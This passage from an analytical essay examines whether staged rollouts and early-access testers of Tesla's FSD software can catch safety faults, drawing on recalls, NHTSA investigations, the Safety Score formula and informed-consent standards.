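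The model leaves out other road users, who may brake or swerve and prevent a crash after the driver misses an error. It also leaves out how the share of errors that drivers miss depends on the type of error. A car drifting slowly towards the kerb gives the driver several seconds to react, while a sudden swerve may give less than one. Supervision therefore keeps a larger share of slow errors than sudden ones from showing up as crashes.

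### Who goes first

Tesla's choice of first users probably makes the missed share unusually low. For nearly a year, the testers were about 2,000 employees and "superfans", according to Covering Companies (2021), a journalism school's site. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla starts FSD v13 rollout to early access non-employees (Release Notes)* lists selected private investors, social media influencers and YouTubers with channels about Tesla among the first customers to get version 13. In 2025 Tesla sent version 14.1.3 to "the usual early access beta testers group" before general owners, according to Tesla Oracle's *General Tesla owners start getting the FSD v14.1.3 (2025.32.8.15) update*.

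Enthusiasts know the system's habits and expect it to make mistakes. They may also find more errors than an ordinary owner would, since someone who films the same awkward left turn with every new version is looking for errors. So a first wave of enthusiasts can be good at finding faults but still be a poor guide to how often other people will crash.

The cars and roads are unrepresentative too. Outside the early access group, version 15 apparently went first only to recent Model Ys, which can't reveal a fault that depends on the camera position in another model. Some of the first cars to get version 15.0.2 were in Florida, where two weeks of driving would reveal little about how the software performs in snow.

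### The Safety Score

From autumn 2021, Tesla used a driving score called the Safety Score, which runs from 0 to 100, to admit owners. Tesla fitted the original formula to 6 billion miles of data from its cars, as Crider reported in *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving* (2021). Tesla defines the formula's five inputs in *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

| Input | What the car measures | Highest value counted | Points lost at that value |
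|---|---|---|---|
| W: collision warnings | Forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles | 101.9 | 51 |
| B: hard braking | Time slowing by more than 0.3g, as a percentage of time slowing by more than 0.1g | 7.4 | 22 |
| T: aggressive turning | Time with sideways acceleration above 0.4g, as a percentage of time above 0.2g | 17.1 | 6 |
| U: unsafe following | Time less than one second behind the car ahead, as a percentage of time less than three seconds behind | 60 | 1 |
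| D: forced disengagement | 1 if the assistance shut off after three warnings to the driver, otherwise 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last column follows from the formula and assumes that the driver is perfect on the other four inputs. Tesla first predicts the number of collisions per million miles, P, and then converts it into a score:

P = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^U × 1.317958^D

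Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × P

If all five inputs are zero, P is 0.68 and the score is 100. A score of 80 corresponds to a P of 1.57, so under Tesla's model, drivers with a perfect score would crash less than half as often as drivers with a score of 80. Tesla calculates a score each day and averages up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more miles.

Events that happen while the car is steering itself don't count towards the first four inputs. The score therefore mostly measures how smoothly someone drives by hand, even though a tester's job is to watch the car drive itself. Only forced disengagement directly measures attention to the system, and it lowers that day's score by about five points.

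Some owners also learned to drive for a higher score. Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* quotes one who said that running yellow lights and rolling through stop signs had raised his score, a claim the outlet did not confirm. InsideEVs described a test drive in which the driver could speed, ignore red lights and leave his indicators off without losing points. Tesla later added speeding, late-night driving and driving without a seatbelt to the formula, and stopped counting hard braking at yellow lights that the car detects.

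The current version would be even less useful for choosing testers. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, miles driven with FSD now count as 100 in the combined score shown on the app's main screen. A driver who scores 80 when driving manually and uses FSD for three-quarters of their miles gets a combined score of 95, however closely they watch the road while using it.

Tesla first admitted owners with perfect safety scores, as Hetzner described in *Tesla's overseas diehards question their faith* (2021), and then quickly lowered the minimum. Musk planned to admit about 1,000 owners a day, according to Cantu's *Tesla Owners Need A High Safety Score If They Want FSD Beta* (2021). By June 2022 the minimum seemed to be about 95, though Loveday's *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (2022) cited reports of owners getting in with 93 and even 91. About 100,000 owners were in the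 programme by then.

In September 2022 Tesla lowered the requirement to a score of 80 and at least 100 miles driven on Autopilot, according to Cihak's *Tesla is pushing FSD Beta automatically to owners who qualify*. That expanded the programme to about 160,000 owners, InsideEVs reported. A minimum of 80 can't have kept many people out, since Tesla had said at the launch that most drivers had a score of 80, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Later that year Tesla dropped the requirement altogether for North American owners who had bought FSD, InsideEVs reported in *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*.

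Starting with careful drivers is sensible if the aim is to prevent injuries, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Over those fourteen months or so, Tesla kept changing the software while admitting drivers with lower and lower scores. If the crash rate had stayed level, better software could have been offsetting worse driving, or both could have stayed about the same.

### Choosing the first cars at random

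A maker can keep the order of its stages and still choose owners at random within each stage. Suppose 100,000 owners qualify for the next stage. The maker picks 10,000 of them at random to receive the new version and leaves the other 90,000 on the old one. It should then compare the two groups in full, counting owners who were picked but delayed installing the update as part of the first group, because people who install at once may drive differently from people who wait.

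The 18 million miles in the example are enough only if the maker knows the old version's crash rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a comparison group that drives only as much as the first wave, each group needs roughly twice as many miles. If the group still on the old version is nine times as large as the first wave, the increase is much smaller.

Random selection makes the comparison fair, but crashes remain just as rare. It also doesn't show how drivers outside the eligible group would do, so a result from owners with scores above 95 is little evidence about owners who score 70. I therefore expect random selection to help most in the later stages, once the maker admits ordinary drivers.

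### Watching for longer

Tesla's stages have sometimes been very short. Version 14.3 went from early access users to a wider release within the same week, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla teases V15 update with 10x larger unsupervised AI system*. A 60-day stage would give the maker in the example a good chance of noticing a doubled rate of serious crashes. It would also give drivers time to relax, and their lapses start to matter once they do.

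But the software rarely stays the same for 60 days. Version 15.0.2 followed the first release of version 15 within two weeks. Strict engineers would restart the mileage count with each build, but they might then never finish it. Adding the miles together assumes that the patch changed nothing important. That assumption is probably fine for a display fix but much less safe for a new neural network.

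In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock's approach for ignoring everything about a car except its miles without accidents. He and his colleagues instead ask how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had from designing and testing the car, and their later work allows for changes to the car. This is more realistic, since no maker starts from complete ignorance. But he adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A maker that trusted its simulator too much will therefore still be overconfident after two weeks without incident.

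If the new version is safer, every extra week of delay also means crashes that the update would have prevented.

### Counting takeovers and near misses

The most promising remedy is to count something more common than crashes. If cars make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, the first wave in the example produces about 30 errors a day. If a new version doubled that rate, the maker would see the change on the first day instead of the sixtieth. Over the fortnight, the maker would expect 420 errors, enough to detect a 15% rise about nine times out of ten. The detection rate would be somewhat lower in practice because the errors aren't independent. The same driver may meet the same badly painted junction every morning, for example.

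Takeovers, in which the driver steps in, are the obvious thing to count. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Musk praised figures from owners that put version 13.2 at 724 highway miles per critical intervention, compared with 85 for the various builds of version 12.5. Unless the samples were very small, an improvement that large is unlikely to be pure chance. But volunteers supplied the data, and different people may have reported on each version, or driven it on different roads.

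Tesla's claim for version 15 is also about critical interventions, which it says the new vision network cuts by a factor of 25. Faisal reports Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles with the old network. Even a tiny first wave could test a change of that size. A hundred cars each driving 30 miles a day would have about 21 critical interventions in two weeks at the old rate, and probably one or none at the new rate.

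Takeovers have a serious weakness as a safety measure, though, because they count only the errors that drivers catch. When the drivers who missed 1 error in 100 start to miss 1 in 20, they catch 95% of errors instead of 99%. Their takeovers fall by 4% while their crashes increase fivefold, so on a chart of takeovers the system would seem to be getting slightly better. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, because they are nervous or in a hurry.

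Engineers can exclude some needless takeovers from the data by working out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this with trained test drivers. The method relies on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, and it can't find errors that nobody noticed.

The maker can look for near misses in the car's own data, such as a gap to a cyclist that closed to half a second. This doesn't depend on the driver's judgement, but it works only if the car detected the cyclist. If it didn't, it will drive past her without recording anything unusual. The maker would therefore need people or separate software to check a random sample of video, including trips on which the car reported no problems.

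The rule of three also applies to a count of zero near misses. In the evidence for its European application, Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests with no safety-critical events, each test being one encounter with something like a traffic light, roundabout or crossing. If the tests were independent, the true rate would probably be below one event per 77,000 encounters. That is reassuring for one driver, who might take four years to reach 77,000 encounters at 50 a day. Across 10,000 cars, it would still allow six or seven safety-critical events every day. Tesla also ran the tests on fixed routes, so the rate elsewhere could be higher.

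## What have staged rollouts caught and missed in practice?

Version 10.3 of FSD Beta is the clearest public example of the first wave of a rollout catching a fault. Tesla sent it to early access customers late on Saturday, 23 October 2021. By Sunday morning, owners were reporting that their cars sounded collision warnings or braked hard with nothing in the way. This chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, Tesla's notice of the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Tesla reacted within hours by stopping the rollout and returning cars to the previous version, and it began sending a corrected build on Monday.

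The recall covered 11,728 cars according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, a copy of NHTSA's summary, or 11,704 according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘recalls’ 11,704 vehicles over automatic emergency braking issue, already done over-the-air* (2021). "Recall" is the legal term, but the owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere, and Tesla had already sent the fix when it filed the form.

The fault appeared in cars waking from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car watches its surroundings, or from a standby mode for moving the car without a driver, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Both modes put an onboard chip into a low-power state. After the car woke, a communication failure could make it misjudge other vehicles' speeds. Sometimes it calculated a negative speed for them, and the safety systems reacted as if a collision were coming, according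 to NHTSA's copy of the filing. Owners online called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

Tesla had delayed 10.3 to fix a fault its testers found in left turns at traffic lights, but they missed the braking fault. Musk wrote at the time that the beta was public because no company could test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. He has a point in general, but it's a weak excuse for the braking fault. Owners use Sentry Mode every day, so a few more days of employees parking their cars normally would probably have exposed it.

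Tesla also sent the update to more customers than it needed to find the fault. If even one car in fifty braked without cause on the Sunday, a first wave of 500 would have included about ten of them, enough to stop the release. The other 11,200 or so owners could have kept the old version. But Tesla had let only a small share of FSD buyers into the programme by then. If the programme had been as large as it was in early 2023, the same release would have reached about thirty times as many people.

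### Rolling stops

Customers can warn a maker about a fault only if someone regards it as one. Tesla designed the first FSD release, in October 2020, to let cars roll through some stop signs. A car could cross at up to 5.6 mph if it met seven conditions, according to *Tesla recalls 54000 models with FSD beta for rolling stop functionality* (Hill, 2022). The conditions included stop signs on every approach to the junction and no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby.

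The rolling-stop function went first to a small group of chosen drivers and had spread to 53,822 cars by the time of the recall, according to NHTSA. Owners almost certainly noticed it. Tesla even stated in the settings menu that the car might perform rolling stops under the "Assertive" driving profile.

Tesla dropped the function after the regulator took an interest. It met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss rolling stops and decided on a recall on 20 January, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The function had been released exactly fifteen months earlier. Consumer Reports noted that Tesla had told NHTSA it knew of no related crashes or injuries. Tesla planned to disable the function with an over-the-air update in early February.

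Musk said there had been "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Many human drivers do the same, and the lack of known crashes is some evidence for his view. But the car relied on its own detection to judge whether the view was clear. If it failed to detect a child at the crossing, it would keep rolling, whereas a full stop would give the driver and the child another second or two to react. The fleet was too small for a crash count to show whether losing that time made crashes more likely.

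The question was unlikely to come up at any stage of the rollout, because a canary release shows whether software does something its maker didn't intend, and Tesla intended this behavior.

### Faults that every version shares

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, nearly all of those in the United States with FSD Beta. The software could drive through some junctions on a yellow light that was about to turn red, or pause too briefly at stop signs. It could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, Tesla described these as "specific and rare circumstances" in which the car might break local traffic laws or customs, raising the risk of a collision if the driver didn't step in.

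NHTSA had asked for this recall in late January. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, and reported 18 warranty claims that might be related and no known injuries. It stopped giving the software to new customers until it had a corrected version, then sent that version over the air.

Many enthusiasts, some of whom filmed every release, hadn't put a stop to behaviour like this. One likely reason is that a canary release compares the new version with the old one. If both leave a turn-only lane in the wrong direction equally often, the comparison shows no change and the release goes ahead. A version that does it slightly less often is an improvement, but the car is still breaking the law. To catch such a fault, the maker has to compare each version with a fixed standard, such as the traffic code.

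Turn-only lanes also came up again in October 2025, when NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Some of the reports described cars driving straight on from these lanes. FSD had since moved to version 12's neural network, and a correction to the older code wouldn't carry over automatically, so this may be a new fault that looks like the old one. Either way, a maker that rewrites its software has to test again for every fault it has already fixed.

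### Two open investigations

NHTSA usually investigates a suspected defect in two steps. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis, and then it closes the case or seeks a recall. It currently has one investigation of FSD at each step.

| | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 7 October 2025 | 17 October 2024 |
| Step | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis since 18 March 2026 |
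| Cars covered | About 2.9 million | About 2.4 million at first, 3.2 million since the upgrade |
| Cases at the opening | 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes | 4 crashes |
| Later count | 80 reports by 3 December 2025 | 9 crashes, and 6 more incidents under review |
| Known harm | 23 people injured in the first 58 incidents | 1 person killed and 1 injured in the 9 crashes |

The traffic reports mostly concern red lights and lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which a car using FSD approached a red light, entered the junction anyway and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely first. A driver who has just watched the car stop has little reason to expect it to set off again, and may have no time to brake when it does. NHTSA is therefore asking whether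 some of FSD's actions are too sudden for anyone to supervise, which can't be determined from a count of takeovers.

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority helped NHTSA establish that the fault might be repeatable there, and Tesla has since acted to fix it at that junction. A small first wave spread across a continent could easily include nobody who drives through Joppa, even though people who live there might encounter the fault every week. Tesla could look for such places by checking where owners take over most often, but fixing one junction doesn't show whether FSD misreads similar lights elsewhere.

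By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports, including 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from carmakers and 4 media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The rise from 58 isn't good evidence that FSD was getting worse, because several reports can describe the same incident and news of the investigation may have prompted more owners to complain. The agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD each month and the software version involved in each incident. With those figures, it could at least compare periods dominated by different versions.

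Tesla was slow to answer. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, because its keyword search for traffic violations also returned many unrelated items. It expected to analyse only about ten incidents a week after that, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla evidently hadn't sorted its incident records by type of violation, which would be natural if it were checking each new version for violations. It may, however, have a better system for spotting red-light violations in the cars' own data.

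In March 2026 NHTSA extended the final deadline for Tesla to submit its accounts of individual crashes to 17 April. The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September and NHTSA had ordered no recall, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a consultancy's article on the Chinese news portal Sina.

### When the cameras can't see

The visibility investigation concerns the software that should detect when FSD's cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or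 never detected it.

In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a car using FSD hit a pedestrian. Tesla filed its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

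Tesla said the system had driven more than 10 billion miles by May 2026, Sina reports, so the nine known crashes amount to roughly one per billion miles. The true rate is probably higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Even if the rate were ten times as high, a first wave driving 4.2 million miles, as in the earlier example, would have only about a 4% chance of even one such crash, so slower stages would hardly have helped.

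The glare was common, however. Tesla could have looked for moments when glare nearly blinded the cameras and the software gave no warning, which must happen far more often than crashes. As with near misses, the car can't log what it fails to recognise, so Tesla would have needed people to review video taken while driving towards a low sun.

In 2024 Tesla also replaced the red alert and chime that told drivers FSD was degraded with a silent yellow alert. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety. Tesla may have had a decent reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a change like this is hard to judge from a small first wave. Drivers will probably like the quieter car, and they may take over less often because they don't know that anything is wrong, and both would look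 like improvements.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The contents aren't public, and the title alone doesn't prove that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake. If they did, Tesla would have known about the fault before any customer drove with it, and a first wave of users would have had less to discover.

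NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla means by "regressions", a measure that appears often in Tesla's internal documents. Engineers generally use the word for something that worked in an earlier version and has become worse. The definition matters because checking only for regressions in this narrow sense would miss faults that the old and new versions share.

In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of its questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that the upgrade to an engineering analysis could give NHTSA the basis for seeking a recall. NHTSA typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would finish by about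 September 2027. Both cases are therefore most likely still open in December 2026, with no recall from either.

An open investigation isn't a finding that the software is defective. The day NHTSA sent the visibility letter, it closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Investigations are also very slow compared with rollouts, since Tesla may release dozens of updates in the time NHTSA takes to examine one fault.

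Tesla's robotaxis raise another problem because they have no owner in the driver's seat to notice and complain when the car's behavior changes. In September 2026 someone asked NHTSA to investigate them for speeding in active school zones, and sent three video links as evidence. In October the agency opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 cars, and it has to decide whether to grant the request. The allegation is unproven. If it's true, Tesla could have found the fault first, because its cars record their own speed and the limits are public.

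### Rivian and Jeep

Other carmakers have sent out faulty updates too. The two best-known cases didn't involve driver assistance, but they show what staging can do about an ordinary software mistake.

In November 2023 Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, released an update with the wrong security certificates. The update blanked the screens of the cars that installed it, though most could still be driven. Owners reported the problem the same day, and Rivian cancelled the rollout after the update reached about 3% of its cars. Rivian's head of software said the company had sent out the wrong build and warned that some cars might need a physical repair.

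Because the rollout was staged, about 97% of owners never had the problem. A smaller first wave would have spared most of the rest, since a blank screen is obvious as soon as the car restarts. Rivian could probably have avoided the problem entirely by first installing the exact release file on one of its own cars, because employee tests of a different build don't protect customers.

Jeep's case was more dangerous. One weekend in October 2025, its parent company, Stellantis, sent an update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The cars started normally afterwards, but some lost power while moving, sometimes on a highway. Owners described the failures on online forums. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a corrected one within a couple of days.

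A check straight after installation would have missed this fault, because it appeared only once the cars were driven. Updating a few hundred cars first and waiting a day would probably have been enough to catch it, since the failures began so soon. The people in those cars would still have risked losing power in fast traffic, when an attentive driver can do little except steer for the side of the road. Smaller stages would have put fewer people in danger without reducing the danger to each of them.

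### Faults that leave no public record

In the cases where a first wave helped, the fault was frequent and drivers could feel or see it at once, as with FSD 10.3 and the Rivian and Jeep updates. For most of the other faults, regulators, police or members of the public had to press for action. This pattern is consistent with a small group of drivers being more likely to encounter frequent faults than rare ones, but it comes from a handful of cases that aren't a representative sample of rollouts.

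When a maker finds a fault in its employees' cars and fixes it before the release to customers, there is normally no public record. The same is true when a maker stops a rollout after the first hundred customers because the new version hesitates at roundabouts, as long as nobody regards that as a safety defect. Staging may have prevented many crashes in this way, so judging it by recalls alone understates its benefits.

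Some failures also go unrecorded. An owner whose car drifts over a line may correct it and never file a complaint. After a crash, the police may not know that the software was steering, and Tesla's trouble identifying its own visibility crashes suggests that even the maker can't always identify such crashes later. Nobody outside the companies can work out what share of faults a first wave catches, because the records of both caught and missed faults are incomplete.

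The recalls also don't show whether the next update was safer. When Tesla replaced update 2026.20.6 partway through its rollout, owners had no way to tell whether it had caught a dangerous fault before anybody was hurt or was fixing a minor one, such as a spelling mistake in a menu.

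## Do early buyers give valid consent?

Tesla's first testers probably gave better consent than most later owners. They were enthusiasts who expected problems, and the software made mistakes so often that they could hardly forget to watch it. Later owners got smoother software, which gave them less reason to pay attention, and from 2024 its name no longer marked it as unfinished.

The usual standard for consent comes from the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a US national commission set out ethical principles for research on people (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). People need to know what they are agreeing to (information), understand it (comprehension), and agree without coercion or undue influence (voluntariness). They should also be able to withdraw at any time.

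The commission wrote for medicine and the behavioural sciences, and declined to make policy for social experiments because their problems might differ. The research rules don't normally cover a carmaker's rollout either. The three elements are still a useful test, because someone's choice does little to justify putting them in danger if they made it in ignorance or under pressure.

### What Tesla told its testers

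Tesla emailed owners before they could use FSD Beta. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) quotes the email, which warned that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". It told owners to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, especially at blind corners, at junctions and in narrow spaces. Tesla also said it would collect driving data linked to their cars, and gave an address to write to if they wanted to leave the programme.

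The warning is blunt and clear, but it doesn't cover everything a volunteer might want to know. The commission suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who needs enough information to decide whether to take part, knowing that the procedure isn't necessary for their own care and perhaps isn't fully understood. Such a volunteer would probably ask how often the car does the wrong thing and which mistakes Tesla already knew about, and the email included neither.

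Some of the information buyers lacked didn't exist, because Tesla hadn't yet found every fault. When version 9 of the beta came out in 2021, Musk wrote that there would be "unknown issues, so please be paranoid", and a general warning is about the best anyone can do for unknown faults. But Tesla could have listed the faults it knew about with each release.

Tesla also restricted what testers could tell other people. Members of its Early Access Program signed a confidentiality agreement. Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* quotes the terms, which several testers confirmed in 2021. Testers could not speak to the media or give journalists test rides. Tesla encouraged them to consider posting fewer videos and reminded them that a lot of people wanted the company to fail. One tester, Galileo Russell, posted a video of a drive in Seattle during which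 the car swerved towards pedestrians on a crossing and he had to brake and take the wheel. After a clip spread on Twitter, he deleted the video and said Tesla didn't want testers to share everything.

These terms hardly affected the consent of the testers, who could see the car's mistakes from the driver's seat, but they mattered more for owners who joined later. Tesla released no data on how the beta performed, so those owners had to rely largely on the testers' videos, and Tesla had asked the testers to be selective. The Belmont Report says that researchers should never withhold information about risks to get people to cooperate. Tesla's terms made the public picture of the beta more favorable, though they didn't hide the risks, since plenty of alarming clips stayed online.

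### The name and the advertising

Tesla's warning went to people who had bought a product named Full Self-Driving. Raj Rajkumar, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the name extremely misleading and predicted that drivers would become complacent, according to ABC17 News' *Tesla owners warned of 'full self-driving' risks even before fatal crash*. NHTSA said at the time that it had no authority over advertising and referred questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

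In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry also called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the system doesn't take over the whole task of driving. Tesla had offered in September talks to change it, and the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the sales pitch barely changed. On its German page, Tesla still promises that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and claims that the system is seven times safer than human drivers. A footnote explains that the comparison is with an estimated US average. In the United States, Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

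The safety claim could mislead buyers more than the old name did. The figure reflects the safety of the software with a driver supervising it, but a buyer could easily take it as a reason to watch the road less, which would reduce that safety.

Changing a system's name may do little by itself to stop drivers from overestimating what it can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of driver assistance, roughly 200 for each of three systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 53% of people with GM's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of people with Autopilot, Tesla's older system for highways, and 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

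The system with the most modest name had the lowest figure, which fits Rajkumar's view. But the name "Super Cruise" hardly suggests a car that drives itself, and its users were the most comfortable. GM lets them take their hands off the wheel, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners of the three systems also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of the design, the advertising or differences among the owners.

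### Test drivers and customers

Companies that develop driverless cars generally don't have customers supervise unfinished software. Waymo, Cruise and Argo AI said in 2021 that they tested on private tracks, with trained safety drivers, or both, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. Jake Fisher, who runs the magazine's car testing, said Tesla's customers were "paying to be test engineers".

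SAE International also publishes guidance, J3018, on testing prototype level 3 to 5 systems on public roads, including advice on training the test driver who has to take over. It doesn't formally apply to FSD, a level 2 system, but an FSD driver has much the same job as a test driver, which is to watch unfinished software and correct it in time.

An employer can train a test driver before the first trip, limit the length of shifts and take the driver off the road after a lapse. Tesla's main check on new testers from autumn 2021 was the Safety Score, which mostly measured how smoothly they drove the car themselves. The Belmont Report says that researchers have a greater duty to check people's understanding when the risks are more serious, and that a written or oral test may sometimes be suitable. A ten-question quiz about what the car can't do would have been cheap, and Tesla could have shown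 it on the car's screen before the first drive.

Musk said in March 2021 that Tesla had removed the beta from drivers who didn't pay enough attention. ABC17 News couldn't confirm that, and reported that two testers had sometimes covered the driver-facing camera. One of them said Tesla hadn't mentioned it.

Training and pay don't guarantee attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. A paid safety driver was behind the wheel, and investigators blamed her inattention as well as the software and Uber's safety culture. Many companies then began to monitor their test drivers more closely, so supervision may matter as much as training.

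### What the testers understood

Nordhoff and colleagues recruited 103 Tesla drivers through Tesla forums and social media and interviewed them over Zoom between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. About 84 had FSD Beta as well as Autopilot, and the rest had only Autopilot. The group was 91% male, with an average age of 43, and 30% were engineers. On average, they had used FSD Beta for eight months and Autopilot for more than two years.

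The table gives the number of drivers who mentioned each effect.

| Effect | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Driving took less effort | 73 | 0 |
| Driving took more effort | 0 | 25 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | 0 |
| Driving without hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering or falling asleep | 15 | 0 |
| Being readier to take over | 0 | 31 |

Some drivers using Autopilot hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of their hands, and one reported driving 44 miles without looking up. The same group watched FSD Beta nervously. One driver had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, and others compared supervising it to babysitting. These drivers, at least, seem to have understood Tesla's warning about FSD Beta.

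The drivers had good reason to describe themselves as careful, and one researcher sorted all the answers, so the counts of zero shouldn't be taken too literally. One man said he had nodded off "using FSD" on long, empty highways, though Nordhoff and colleagues list his account under Autopilot. He may simply have mixed up the names, but a driver who doesn't know which system is steering can't know which warning applies.

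The wording of the email probably explains little of the difference between the two columns, because the same drivers used both systems and Tesla told them to pay attention with both. FSD Beta's mistakes kept reminding them to do so. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice that such systems become most dangerous when people start to trust them. If he is right, each improvement in FSD takes away some of the experience that made the early testers' consent well informed.

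### Attention after the first weeks

Other studies have found that drivers pay less attention as they get used to a system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

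Drivers also get used to the warnings. A 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot. Their cars gave 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and the drivers responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel (Malay Mail, 2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many of them learned how long they had between warnings, and some used the time to continue whatever was distracting them. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, but the study shows that a driver can satisfy the warnings without supervising the car.

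The evidence about FSD from 2026 is more worrying but much less systematic. On 10 September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary asking for action on drivers who sleep in moving Teslas. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers block the cabin camera or wear hats and sunglasses to fool it. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still described dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada.

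Nobody can tell from 43 videos how often drivers fall asleep at the wheel. Tesla has well over a million FSD subscribers, so these drivers could be a tiny minority. The problem could also be bigger than the videos suggest, because most people who fall asleep at the wheel aren't filmed. Some of the videos may be jokes, and a video from the next lane seldom shows whether Autopilot or FSD was on. Tesla could produce better figures from its own cabin cameras.

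*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (Reuters, 2026) reports that misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features emerged as the biggest risks to road safety in a survey of transport specialists, ahead of mechanical problems. The survey measured opinion rather than what drivers do.

Fading attention matters more when owners use the system heavily. Some owners now use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). An owner who read the warning two years ago and has since had hundreds of uneventful trips may still remember it but no longer believe it. For that owner's consent to be meaningful, Tesla has to ask again after substantial software changes, such as version 15.

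### Pressure to take part

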